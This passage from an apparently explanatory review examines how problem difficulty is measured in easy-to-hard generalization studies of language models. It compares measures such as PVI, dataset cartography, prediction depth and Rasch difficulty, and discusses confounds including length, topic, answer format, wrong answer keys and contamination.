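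The hardest CoLA sentence was "Wash you!", labeled ungrammatical, with a PVI of −4.6 bits. Seeing the sentence made the model about 25 times less confident in that label. Another of the ten hardest was "Cynthia chewed.", also labeled ungrammatical, although the researchers point out that it may be correct English.

A problem's PVI also depends on the rest of the training data. The comment "That was great!" may have a different PVI in a set of restaurant reviews than in a set of film reviews. An easy-to-hard study would normally calculate PVI using models trained on easy and hard problems together. The scores would then measure how hard a problem is for a model that has seen hard examples, but the study tests models that have seen only easy ones.

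Like loss, PVI is less suitable for long written answers, and it requires fine-tuning two models. *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) adapts PVI to in-context learning, and *Quality over Quantity* (2025) uses PVI to shrink training sets.

### Watching a model learn

PVI describes a model after training. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, instead follow a model through training. After every epoch (a full pass through the training data), they record the probability *p*ₑ that the model gives to each example's correct label. Over *E* epochs, they calculate

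confidence: μ = (1/*E*) Σ *p*ₑ

variability: σ = √((1/*E*) Σ (*p*ₑ − μ)²)

Suppose the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 for one example and 0.6 at every epoch for another. Both have a confidence of 0.6, but the variability is 0.27 for the first example and zero for the second. Neither number depends on the order of the epochs, so the first example would get the same scores if its probabilities came in reverse order, even though the model would then be forgetting the answer instead of learning it.

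Swayamdipta and colleagues call examples easy to learn if confidence is high and variability low, hard to learn if both are low, and ambiguous if variability is high. On SNLI, annotators agreed more on examples with high confidence. Once confidence was known, variability did little to help predict their agreement.

They also trained RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, on different thirds of WinoGrande. The table shows its accuracy on WinoGrande and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a separately written test of the same kind.

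| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Third with the highest confidence | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hard-to-learn third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the easiest third gave the worst results on both tests. But these tests were not limited to hard problems, so the results don't give an SGR. As in the Rubik's Cube experiment, the model had to learn much of the task from its training examples, which may explain why easy ones were less useful than hard ones.

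Some easy examples were still necessary. When the researchers trained only on the most ambiguous 17%, accuracy stayed at chance. Replacing a tenth of these examples with easy ones was enough for the model to learn, and it then did better on WinoGrande than a model trained on a random sample of the same size.

The hard-to-learn group includes examples with wrong labels. Swayamdipta and colleagues used confidence to flag suspicious examples and checked a sample of them by hand. About two thirds of the sampled WinoGrande examples and three quarters of the SNLI ones were mislabeled or ambiguous.

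### The layer at which a prediction settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure how difficult an image is by how many layers a neural network needs to classify it. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose activations are most similar to the image's and take the most common label among them. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. If the most common labels at layers 1 to 6 are dog, cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, and the network's answer is cat, the prediction depth is 4.

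Networks were more often correct on images with a low prediction depth, and when networks were trained separately, their predictions for these images usually agreed. The networks also learned these images earlier in training. Prediction depth correlated more strongly between two convolutional networks, which have similar designs, than between a convolutional network and a simpler type of network.

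Prediction depth can distinguish some kinds of difficulty that a pass rate combines. Baldock and colleagues measured each image's depth both when the image and its label were in the training set and when the image was left out. If the depth is low when the image is left out but high when it is included, the network quickly classifies the image as one thing and has trouble fitting the label, so the label may be wrong. If the depth is high in both cases, the image is probably ambiguous.

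It is not obvious how to apply this to a language model that reasons before it answers. Such a model may write thousands of tokens, each of which passes through every layer, so there may be no single layer where the model settles on its answer. The number of reasoning tokens is probably a closer equivalent, though it has the weaknesses already described.

### How well do these measures agree?

In *No Simple Answer to Data Complexity*, Cook, Lalor and Abbasi (2025) trained 220 models on five text classification tasks, such as detecting depression from interview transcripts. They compared seven difficulty measures, including each example's average loss during training. This average had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with Rasch difficulty and 0.42 with the number of times a model forgot an example, meaning it got the example right after one epoch and wrong after a later one.

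Cook and colleagues recommend simply storing the training loss, since it requires no extra computation and, they say, gives similar rankings. But the correlation is only 0.43, so an experimenter who picked the hardest 30% of problems by training loss instead of Rasch difficulty would replace about half of the hard set.

The study found no meaningful correlation between loss and PVI, which is surprising. Four of the tasks had two labels that were about equally common, so the model that doesn't see the text should give each label a probability of about 50%. PVI should then be about 1 bit minus the loss, and the two measures should rank examples in nearly opposite order. The missing correlation may come from how the study calculated or averaged the scores, so it is weak evidence that loss and PVI measure different things.

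### Noise, rare topics and answers the model already knows

A long message can mean that the labels are hard to learn or that there is nothing to learn. If the labels of 1,000 four-option questions are random, they take about 2,000 bits, because no amount of training helps. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate learning from noise by subtracting what the final model still can't predict:

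EDL = MDL − *n* × *L*

Here EDL is the excess description length, *n* is the number of training labels and *L* is the final model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 labels.

| Labels | MDL | Final loss per new question | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known to the model | 100 bits | 0.1 bits | 0 bits |
| Learned during training | 1,000 bits | 0.4 bits | 600 bits |
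| Random | 2,000 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

Donoway and colleagues use the final model's loss on new questions, which keeps memorized random labels from counting as learning. Two other papers from 2026, *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, make a similar subtraction but use the final model's loss on the training labels. A model that memorizes 1,000 random labels has almost no loss on them, so this method would count nearly all of the 2,000 bits as something the model had learned, while the result with new questions is zero.

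EDL is zero both for labels the model already knew and for random labels, so it is not a measure of difficulty on its own. It also applies to a whole dataset rather than a single problem, but an experimenter could calculate it separately for the easy and hard sets. If the hard set had a high MDL and an EDL near zero, that would suggest it consists largely of noise, or of problems that this model can't learn from so few examples.

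An answer can also be hard to learn because its topic is rare. In one of the toy models by Donoway and colleagues, a learner has to see at least one example of every concept in a task before it can generalize. With ten equally common concepts, this takes an average of 29 randomly chosen examples. A simple question about magnets might therefore look hard to learn in a science dataset that has few other questions about magnets.

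Fine-tuning a language model often brings out knowledge from pretraining instead of adding any. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which could be correctly answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single training example may be enough to show the model which kind of answer is wanted, with no further training in arithmetic. The bits counted for that example measure how unclear the task was, not how hard the sum is. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer's tokens, so that learning the format isn't counted as learning the subject.

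Pretraining can also hide difficulty completely. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had seen the test questions during pretraining. If the four small models had memorized the answer to a hard ARC question, their confidence in it would be high at all five training sizes, and the question would be placed in the easy set.

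## Does the choice of measure change the conclusion?

The two largest comparisons of easy and hard training data reached nearly opposite conclusions. Hase and colleagues, who mostly used human measures of difficulty, found that easy data works almost as well as hard data. Kordi and colleagues, who estimated difficulty from language models' answers, found that training helps mainly on problems about as hard as the training data. The choice of measure could explain the disagreement, but the studies also differ in their models, training methods and scores.

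### How well the measures agree

Hase and colleagues report fairly low correlations among their measures, but Llama-2-70b's accuracy fell as problems got harder on nearly every measure, except answer length on MMLU. These findings are compatible. If two measures each correlate at 0.3 with difficulty for the model and have nothing else in common, their correlation with each other is only 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3). Accuracy would fall as problems got harder on either measure, but the two measures would put mostly different problems in the hard set.

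Kordi and colleagues compared human measures and text features with the Rasch difficulties they estimated from thousands of models. The table shows the highest Spearman correlations they report and some that are close to zero or negative.

| Measure | Dataset | Correlation with Rasch difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | MATH | 0.56 |
| Solution steps | GSM8K | 0.49 |
| Question length | BBH | 0.42 |
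| Solution steps | MATH | −0.08 |
| Answer length | MuSR | −0.13 |
| Answer length | MMLU-Pro | −0.28 |

The figure of 0.56 is doubtful, because a caption in the paper's appendix describes the correlations for answer length as consistently negative. The step count may have failed on MATH more because of the data than because of the measure. The study used only level 5 problems, and such a narrow range lowers correlations. Sun and colleagues also note that the written solutions in MATH typically skip many steps.

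A question's difficulty for models can differ from its grade label partly because of its answer options. For example, a high-school question in MMLU-Pro about how many voters a pollster must survey is in the hardest tenth for models. This may be because the formula gives 1,536.64 and the options include both 1,536 and the correct answer, 1,537.

Measures computed from models don't agree closely with one another either. In the comparison by Cook and colleagues, the highest correlation between any two measures was 0.43, and sentence length correlated only weakly with the others. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (2026) similarly found that the linguistic complexity of a text predicted neither how much annotators disagreed about its label nor how hard it was for a model to learn. Human and model measures did agree when both were specific to the task.

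### What a weak correlation does to a split

A split that clearly separates problems on one measure may barely separate them on another. Suppose difficulty follows a bell curve on measures A and B, and an experimenter takes the bottom 30% on A as the easy set and the top 30% as the hard set. The cutoff for the top 30% is 0.524 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the problems above it is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff divided by the share of problems above it:

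0.348 / 0.3 = 1.16

The hard set is therefore, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on A. The easy set is equally far below it, so the two sets' averages are 2.32 standard deviations apart. If A and B have a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, a problem that is *x* standard deviations above the mean on A is, on average, *rx* standard deviations above the mean on B. The sets' averages on B then differ by 2.32*r* standard deviations.

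| Correlation between A and B | Difference on A | Difference on B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| 0.43 | 2.32 | 1.00 |
| 0.56 | 2.32 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

With a correlation of 0.2, the easy and hard sets differ by less than half a standard deviation on B. Sorting problems directly by B into ten equal bins puts the easiest and hardest bins 3.51 standard deviations apart, and the two hardest bins 0.71 apart. A split by school grade could therefore produce a smaller gap in model difficulty than the one between Kordi and colleagues' two hardest bins.

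If generalization depends on difficulty for the model, such a split would make generalization look better than it is. The easy set would contain many problems that are hard for the model, so training on it would be much like training on the hard set, and the SGR would be close to 100%.

### The two main studies

| | Hase and colleagues | Kordi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Measures | six based on people or the text, plus MDL | Rasch difficulty from language models |
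| Split | easy and hard, usually with the middle left out | ten equal bins |
| Datasets | four | six |
| Main model | Llama-2-70b, a base model | Qwen2.5 14B Instruct, plus six smaller instruction-tuned models |
| Main training method | eight or ten examples in the prompt | fine-tuning of all weights |
| Score | SGR | change from zero-shot accuracy |

A base model has only been pretrained, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to answer requests. All the models in both studies are far weaker than today's best.

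The next table shows the SGRs that Hase and colleagues measured by prompting Llama-2-70b, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Dataset | Measure | SGR on hard test problems | Same ratio on all test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 0.96 ± 0.10 | 1.00 ± 0.09 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 0.98 ± 0.36 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |
| ARC | Bloom's taxonomy | 1.00 ± 0.20 | 0.98 ± 0.08 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 0.97 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 0.27 |
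| StrategyQA | Number of facts | 0.72 ± 0.93 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |
| GSM8K | Solution steps | 0.79 ± 0.60 | 0.98 ± 0.39 |

All six estimates on hard problems are between 70% and 100%, but only the intervals for ARC by grade and by Bloom's taxonomy lie entirely above 70%. The ratios on all test problems are more precise, but they measure easy-to-hard generalization less directly because they include easy problems.

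The three ARC results are the closest this table has to a direct test of whether the measure matters, since the dataset, model and training method stay the same. The SGR barely changes across the three measures. But all three are human measures that correlate only weakly with Rasch difficulty for models, so the three splits could have the same weakness.

Kordi and colleagues found that gains shrank as the difficulty gap between the training and test bins widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below zero-shot. On MMLU-Pro, training on the easiest bin helped with neighboring bins but not with the harder half of the dataset. On BBH, training on the hardest bins made the model worse at easy questions. The general pattern was similar for all seven models.

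On the two datasets that both studies used, the conflict is less clear. Training on ARC brought almost no improvement in Kordi and colleagues' experiment, whichever bin they trained on, so this result doesn't show that easy data is worse than hard data. On GSM8K, training carried over moderately well between bins for the Qwen models but mostly not for the Llama models. The bins were the same for both families, so the difficulty measure can't explain that difference.

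Kordi and colleagues give three reasons why their results disagree with earlier work: they measured difficulty on models, used ten bins instead of two or three, and tested a wider range of tasks. In their view, human measures produce overlapping sets, because the hardest problems for models include some of the easiest for people.

### Do other studies follow the same pattern?

The choice of measure doesn't seem to be the main reason for the conflict. If it were, studies that use human measures would generally find broad generalization and studies that use model-based measures would find narrow generalization, but several studies don't fit this pattern.

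Hase and colleagues also split problems by MDL, calculated from smaller language models, and the SGR remained high. Nobody has reported how closely their MDL scores correlate with Kordi and colleagues' Rasch difficulties. If the correlation were 0.43, as Cook and colleagues found for training loss, Hase and colleagues' easy and hard sets would differ by about one standard deviation in Rasch difficulty, a much wider gap than a weakly correlated human measure would give.

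Xi and colleagues also used a model-based measure, and on the simulated shopping site, training on easy tasks gave most of the gain that training on hard tasks did. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones improved performance further. *POPE*, which also used a model's pass rate, found no meaningful transfer from easy mathematics problems to hard ones. Studies that use the same kind of measure can therefore get very different results, perhaps because an agent on a shopping site mainly has to learn how the site works, which easy tasks can teach.

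Four other studies are often cited in this debate.

| Study | Difficulty measure | Training method | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Levels in MATH | Fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with a judge trained on easy problems | Easy-only supervision can match or beat training on all levels |
| Yang and colleagues | Solution steps in GSM8K | Fine-tuning and prompting | Hard data makes models more consistent on related easy questions |
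| Pikus and colleagues | The model's own pass rate | Reinforcement learning | The hardest tenth gives the largest gains |
| Ding and colleagues | Results of people or language models | Fine-tuning | Gains are largest where training and test difficulty match |

Ding and colleagues provide the clearest example of narrow generalization with a human measure of difficulty. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on contest mathematics and GSM8K, and a small GPT-2 model on chess puzzles, using seven difficulty bins for each. The contest and chess ratings came from people's results. They compared each model with one trained on the same number of problems of random difficulty. A model can improve a lot over its zero-shot performance and still do worse than this baseline.

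In all three datasets, gains were largest when the training and test problems were similar in difficulty. On contest mathematics and GSM8K, models trained on the harder problems generalized much worse than the model trained on a mixture. On chess, the gains extended across a wider range of difficulties. Narrow generalization thus appeared whether people or models rated the problems.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, asked a different question. They created pairs of questions in which the hard one requires everything the easy one does and something more. For example, the easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the number of windows. The consistency score is the probability that a model answers an easy question correctly,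 given that it has answered its harder partner correctly:

consistency = Σ *P*(easyᵢ) *P*(hardᵢ) / Σ *P*(hardᵢ)

Suppose a model solves the easy questions in two pairs with probabilities of 90% and 50%, and the hard ones with probabilities of 80% and 20%. Its score, the probability that it solves an easy question given that it solves the hard one, is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 82%. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 92.2% across mathematics, programming and following instructions. It sometimes did better on the harder question of a pair, for instance because an irrelevant detail in the easy question distracted it. So a problem that strictly contains another isn't always harder for a model.

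Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on sets of 2,500 GSM8K problems with different shares of hard problems. Consistency generally rose with that share, although a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy problems did better than hard problems alone. These results don't contradict Hase and colleagues' findings, because the consistency score measures success on easy questions, while the SGR measures success on hard ones.

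Results can also conflict when studies use the same kind of measure and the same general training method. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) and *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) both used reinforcement learning and problems in five difficulty levels. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, small models trained on levels 1 to 3 did about as well as those trained on all five, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did better on level 4 problems when its training left out the hard problems. Training on a random sample of the same size gave worse results than training on the full set, so the improvement didn't come from having less data. But in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, models trained on levels 4 and 5 did best on a test with equal numbers of problems from every level.

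### Other explanations for the conflict

The choice of score can change how strong the generalization looks. The SGR doesn't show how large the gains are, while Kordi and colleagues report only the change from zero-shot accuracy. If easy training adds 2 points on the hard problems and hard training adds 2.5, the SGR is 80%, which looks like strong generalization, but a 2-point gain looks like almost none.

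The SGR can't be calculated exactly from Kordi and colleagues' results because they trained on all the problems in a bin, leaving none in that bin for testing. The closest substitute for hard training data is data from the neighboring bin. Because gains were largest near the training bin, easy data probably recovered less than hard data in several of their datasets. The use of different scores therefore can't explain the whole conflict, particularly where easy training left a model worse than zero-shot.

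The starting model's zero-shot accuracy can matter more than the difficulty of the training data. Hase and colleagues report that Llama-2-70b solved 4.8% of GSM8K problems zero-shot and 56.2% with eight randomly chosen examples in the prompt. The zero-shot prompt asked the model to reason step by step, but a base model may still fail to do so or to give its answer in the expected form. Easy examples can help with both problems as much as hard ones do.

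A low baseline also moves the SGR toward 100%. If two models both score 25% after easy training and 30% after hard training, the SGR is 80% for a base model that starts at 5% but 17% for an instruction-tuned model that starts at 24%.

Pikus and colleagues found that the advantage of training on hard data varied greatly between models. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on the GSM8K test set after reinforcement learning on a tenth of the training problems. The last column divides the gain from the easiest tenth by the gain from the hardest. This ratio resembles the SGR but covers test problems of all difficulties.

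| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth | Easy gain / hard gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 | 21% |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 91% |

The conclusion depends on which model is tested. Easy data appeared nearly useless for Qwen3-4B but nearly as good as hard data for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama started with much lower accuracy, and its repeated attempts at even the easiest problems had mixed results in 21% of training steps, compared with 4% for Qwen3-4B, so it could still learn from them. Models also differed on a task that involves tracking objects as they change places. Phi-4 gained 29.6 points from training on the easiest tenth of examples and 32.8 points from the hardest tenth, while Qwen3-4B gained 0.8 and 13.6 points, respectively.

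Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, can damage abilities the model already has. Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights for five passes through bins of about 76 (MuSR) to 1,203 (MMLU-Pro) problems. When they first fine-tuned on the answers or solutions provided with MATH, every model did significantly worse than zero-shot, so they replaced as many as they could with correct solutions written by Qwen and Llama models. The original solutions were also correct, so a model can get worse for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of its training problems. Some of the losses on other datasets may have similar causes.

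Hase and colleagues' results also depend somewhat on the training method. With QLoRA fine-tuning, the SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but easy data did worse on GSM8K.

The quality of the solutions can also matter. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a 34-billion-parameter model on two collections of solutions, using the same cutoff between levels 3 and 4 of MATH. With solutions written by a base version of GPT-4, the model scored 24.8% after training on easy problems and 25.6% after training on all levels. With higher-quality solutions from ChatGPT, the scores were 32.2% and 35.4%. The gap grew from 0.8 to 3.2 points with no change in the difficulty measure. Sun and colleagues suggest that a model may learn only the format of the task from poor solutions, but also learn how to solve the problems from good ones.

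**The difficulty gap.** Ten bins allow a wider gap than a split into easy and hard halves or thirds, so experiments are more likely to show generalization failing at the extremes. Kordi and colleagues consider their results consistent with Hase and colleagues' observation that performance may decline when the gap is large enough. In Hase and colleagues' study, it declined somewhat between third-grade examples and college questions. Smaller bins also give noisier results. Each ARC bin has 117 questions, so one question changes accuracy by almost a percentage point, and Kordi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the changes in accuracy. Noise alone is unlikely to explain a pattern that appears in seven models, but it could account for individual gains and losses.

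The choice of measure probably explains part of the conflict, because when a human measure correlates weakly with difficulty for the model, the problems it labels easy and hard are about equally difficult for the model. But differences in the starting model and the choice of score could produce much of the disagreement even if both groups had used the same measure.

### An experiment that would isolate the measure

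An experimenter could test the effect of the measure by changing it while keeping the dataset, model, training method and number of examples the same. The difficulty is that a new measure normally changes the test set as well as the training set. To avoid this, the experimenter could rate every problem on both a human measure and a model-based one, and keep only those in the top or bottom 30% on each. With 4,000 problems and a correlation of 0.2, the groups would have roughly these sizes:

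| | Easy for models | Hard for models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 460 | 265 |
| Hard for people | 265 | 460 |

The experimenter would train a separate copy of the model on 160 problems from each of the four groups, then test the four copies and the untrained model on the remaining 300 problems that are hard for both people and models. The copy trained on problems that are hard for both would provide the hard-data score for the SGR.

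If Kordi and colleagues are right about the measure, both copies trained on problems that are easy for models should do poorly and both trained on problems that are hard for models should do well, regardless of how hard people find the problems. If difficulty for people matters instead, the results should depend on how hard people find the training problems. If all four copies do about equally well, neither measure explains the conflict, at least for that model and training method.

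Repeating the test with both a base model and an instruction-tuned one, using both prompting and fine-tuning, would show how much these choices matter. The experimenter should report the gains in percentage points along with the SGR. With 300 test problems, the margin of error on each score is up to about six points, so detecting small differences would require more problems.

The closest experiment is *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025), which compares several difficulty measures within one training setup. Some measures describe the problem, such as the number of reasoning steps or how hard the question is to understand, and others describe how the model being trained responds to it. But a language model estimated the reasoning steps and rated the comprehension difficulty, so these measures don't directly capture difficulty for people. The experiment also changes only the order of the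 training problems. Every model eventually trains on the hard problems, so the results can't show how well a model would do after training on easy ones alone.

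## What else differs between easy and hard problems?

The easy and hard problems in a study can differ in more than difficulty. The hard ones may also be longer, come from another subject, use a different answer format or have incorrect answer keys more often, and the model may have seen more of them in pretraining. Any of these differences can make training on easy problems seem more or less effective than it is.

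### Length

Hase and colleagues used the number of characters in the answer as one measure of difficulty. They left it out for StrategyQA, where every answer is "yes" or "no", because it would have put every "no" in the easy set and every "yes" in the hard set.

If they had kept it, a model fine-tuned only on questions with the answer "no" could learn to always answer "no" and score 0% on the hard test. A model fine-tuned only on "yes" questions could score 100%. With a zero-shot accuracy of 60%, the SGR would be (0 − 60) / (100 − 60), or −150%. This would look like a severe failure of easy-to-hard generalization, even if the two sets were equally difficult.

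Limits on the length of a model's output can also make problems with long solutions look hard. Kordi and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, which is enough for a multiple-choice question but often too few for a worked solution to a level 5 MATH problem. A model that reaches the limit before finishing fails even if it could have solved the problem, and fine-tuning on short solutions could raise its score just by shortening its answers. Hase and colleagues allowed 300 tokens on GSM8K, after checking that this limit didn't lower accuracy on the hard problems.

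### Topic and source

Hase and colleagues tested a model on college questions using either third-grade examples from ARC or high-school examples from MMLU. The high-school examples included mathematics and computer science, which the third-grade examples didn't cover. The lower SGR with third-grade examples could partly reflect this difference in subject rather than the wider difficulty gap.

Their split between high-school and college questions uses only MMLU, and the mix of subjects is similar at both levels. Based on the test-set sizes listed in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024), biology makes up 30% of the high-school questions in the five subjects and 26% of the college ones, while computer science makes up 10% of the high-school questions and 18% of the college ones. If a model answered 80% of biology questions and 50% of all others correctly at both levels,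 its accuracy would be only about one percentage point lower on the college questions.

Splitting one dataset by difficulty can still separate topics if the dataset combines several tasks, as BBH does. One question in its easiest tenth asks for the value of "( not True ) and True and False". If most questions of this type are in the easy bins and most of another type are in the hard ones, a model trained on the hardest bin and tested on the easiest has to switch tasks. This could partly explain why training on BBH's hardest bins made Kordi and colleagues' model worse at easy questions.

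### Answer format and guessing

If a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses at random among *m* options on the rest, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *m*

A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 80% on yes/no questions, 70% with four options, 64% with ten, and 60% on open questions. An experimenter who used yes/no questions as the easy set and open questions as the hard set would see accuracy fall by 20 points with no change in what the model knows.

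Guessing has less effect on the SGR if all the test questions have the same number of options, *m*. Guessing then shrinks the gains from easy and hard training by the same factor, 1 − 1/*m*, which cancels out. Kordi and colleagues report gains in percentage points, where the factor doesn't cancel out. If training raises the share of known answers by 10 points, accuracy rises by 10 points on GSM8K but only 7.5 on ARC.

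A more serious problem for the SGR is that examples may teach the model only the answer format. The SGR could then be close to 100% even if it learned nothing about the subject.

Hase and colleagues tested this explanation with trivial examples in the right format. ChatGPT wrote 50 multiple-choice questions for MMLU, such as what people use to wash dishes, and 40 yes/no questions for StrategyQA, such as whether cheese comes from a plant. The researchers put ten or eight of these in the prompt and tested the open models Llama-2-70b and Mixtral-8x7B on the hard questions. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples, even though the format was always the same. In three of four comparisons, the best set of examples was significantly better than the others. They conclude that the format alone isn't enough to explain generalization to hard questions.

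This result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the format. Picking the best set of examples after seeing the results also makes a significant difference easier to find. On StrategyQA, hard examples didn't help Llama-2-70b in this test, which left out the written reasoning used in the main StrategyQA experiment. Hase and colleagues didn't run the control on ARC, which gave their most precise SGRs, or on GSM8K, where the format probably matters most because the model solved almost nothing zero-shot.

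An experimenter could account for the format by using the score with trivial examples, rather than the zero-shot score, as the floor of the SGR. Suppose a model scores 50% zero-shot, 60% with trivial examples, 61% with easy ones and 64% with hard ones. The usual SGR is 11/14, or 79%. With the higher floor, it is 1/4, or 25%.

Open questions avoid guessing, but a grading program may reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check 56 questions from the PHYBench benchmark that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed five times in a row. In 40 cases, the physicists found the question sound and the model's answer correct. For example, the grading program had given no credit for *P*/(3√6) when the key was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity. If an experimenter chose hard problems by pass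 rate, many would be problems whose answers can be written in several forms.

### Wrong answer keys

Suppose 3% of 1,000 problems have a wrong answer key. Strong models will usually "fail" these problems, so all 30 could end up among the hardest 100. Then 30% of the hardest tenth would have wrong answer keys, and a model that answered everything correctly would score only 70% there. The experimenter might conclude that the model had reached the limit of its ability.

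Wrong answer keys in the test set lower all three scores in the SGR by roughly the same factor, so they have little effect on the ratio. Wrong keys in the hard training set lower only the score for hard training, which raises the SGR. If the true scores are 40% zero-shot, 50% after easy training and 60% after hard training, the SGR is 50%. If wrong keys reduce the last score to 55%, the SGR rises to 67%. When Hase and colleagues deliberately corrupted MMLU labels, easy data became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

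Several groups have audited popular benchmarks. Gema and colleagues had 14 experts check MMLU questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked samples from 15 older benchmarks, including GSM8K. Ansari and colleagues examined the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions written by experts.

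| Benchmark | Questions checked | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 5,700, or 100 per subject | an estimated 6.5% of the benchmark |
| GSM8K | those in a sample of 300 that at least one model got wrong | 27, or 9% of the sample |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol failed in up to five attempts | 86, or 88% of those checked |

These counts include questions that are unclear or contradictory, or that have several correct options. Only about 1.4% of MMLU questions simply have the wrong option marked as correct. One of the flawed GSM8K problems begins with ten cow stalls and later refers to twenty. For other subjects in Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues cite an audit by the research organization FutureHouse. According to the audit's title, about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong.

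Flawed MMLU questions are more common in the hard set that Hase and colleagues used than in the easy set. In their five subjects, Gema and colleagues found 10 flawed questions among 500 at high-school level and 31 among 500 at college level, 25 of them in chemistry. A prompt with ten college questions would contain at least one flawed question nearly half the time, and one with ten high-school questions about a fifth of the time. The additional flaws may have lowered the score for hard examples and so raised the SGR.

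However, flawed questions don't always look hard. On GSM8K, the models that Vendrow and colleagues tested made an average of 10.1 errors before the cleanup and 5.2 after it. The average model had therefore given the expected answer to about 22 of the 27 flawed questions, probably because the intended meaning was clear enough. This fits Kordi and colleagues' finding that under 4% of GSM8K's hardest tenth was mislabeled. The physics audit, by contrast, covered only a strong model's 98 failures. Just eight were real mistakes, and another four were correct answers that the grader had rejected.

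Even specialists can get the answers to their own questions wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished problems from experts in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to web search, solved 49. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found that Astra was right in each case and that their own solutions had subtle errors.

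If Chandra and colleagues had built a hard set from the problems Astra was originally marked as failing, the set would have contained several problems with wrong answer keys and one that the model really failed. That problem asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve. The problem's author started from the equation and so had information the solver lacked, and the solution depends partly on a loose reading of the question.

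### Contamination

A test is contaminated if its questions were in the model's training data. A model that has memorized the answer to a hard question can seem to have generalized from easy ones. Hase and colleagues found a likely case in their own study, where the open model Qwen-72B appeared to have been trained on StrategyQA questions with written reasoning.

Contamination affects the SGR most if examples help the model recall what it has memorized. Suppose that without memorized answers, a model would score 40% zero-shot, 44% after easy training and 50% after hard training, for an SGR of 40%. If both kinds of training also help it recall memorized answers worth 10 points, the scores become 40%, 54% and 60%, and the SGR rises to 70%. If the model recalls the same answers zero-shot, all three scores rise by 10 points and the SGR stays at 40%.

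A model that agrees with wrong answer keys may have memorized them. Gema and colleagues found that in formal logic and professional law, models matched the key on flawed questions about as often as on sound ones, or more often. They suggest that the models may have learned these questions in pretraining. But most of the flawed questions in these two subjects have more than one correct option, so a model could match the key without having seen it.

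New questions don't completely solve the problem, because a model may already have learned the method. In *TheoPhysEval*, four of the five AI systems solved at most three fewer problems with web search turned off, and the fifth solved five more. Many of the problems rely on detailed formulas from published papers, so Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the literature. Each system was tested only once in each condition, so small differences may be due to chance.

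### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy for a difference in topic is to match the easy and hard sets by subject. In MMLU, an experimenter could keep all 546 college test questions in the five subjects and, for each subject, choose as many high-school questions as there are college ones. This would discard 488 of the high-school questions, nearly half. Matching on length as well would leave fewer questions, and there may be few hard problems to match with the very short easy ones.

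Splitting problems within a single topic is stricter but leaves little data. MMLU's test set has 100 college chemistry questions, of which 75 are sound. Even testing on all 75 would give a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

Regression keeps all the data and estimates the effect of each difference separately. With Kordi and colleagues' ten bins, there are 90 pairs of different training and test bins, and an experimenter could fit

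gain = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × difficulty gap + *b*₂ × length gap + *b*₃ × topic difference

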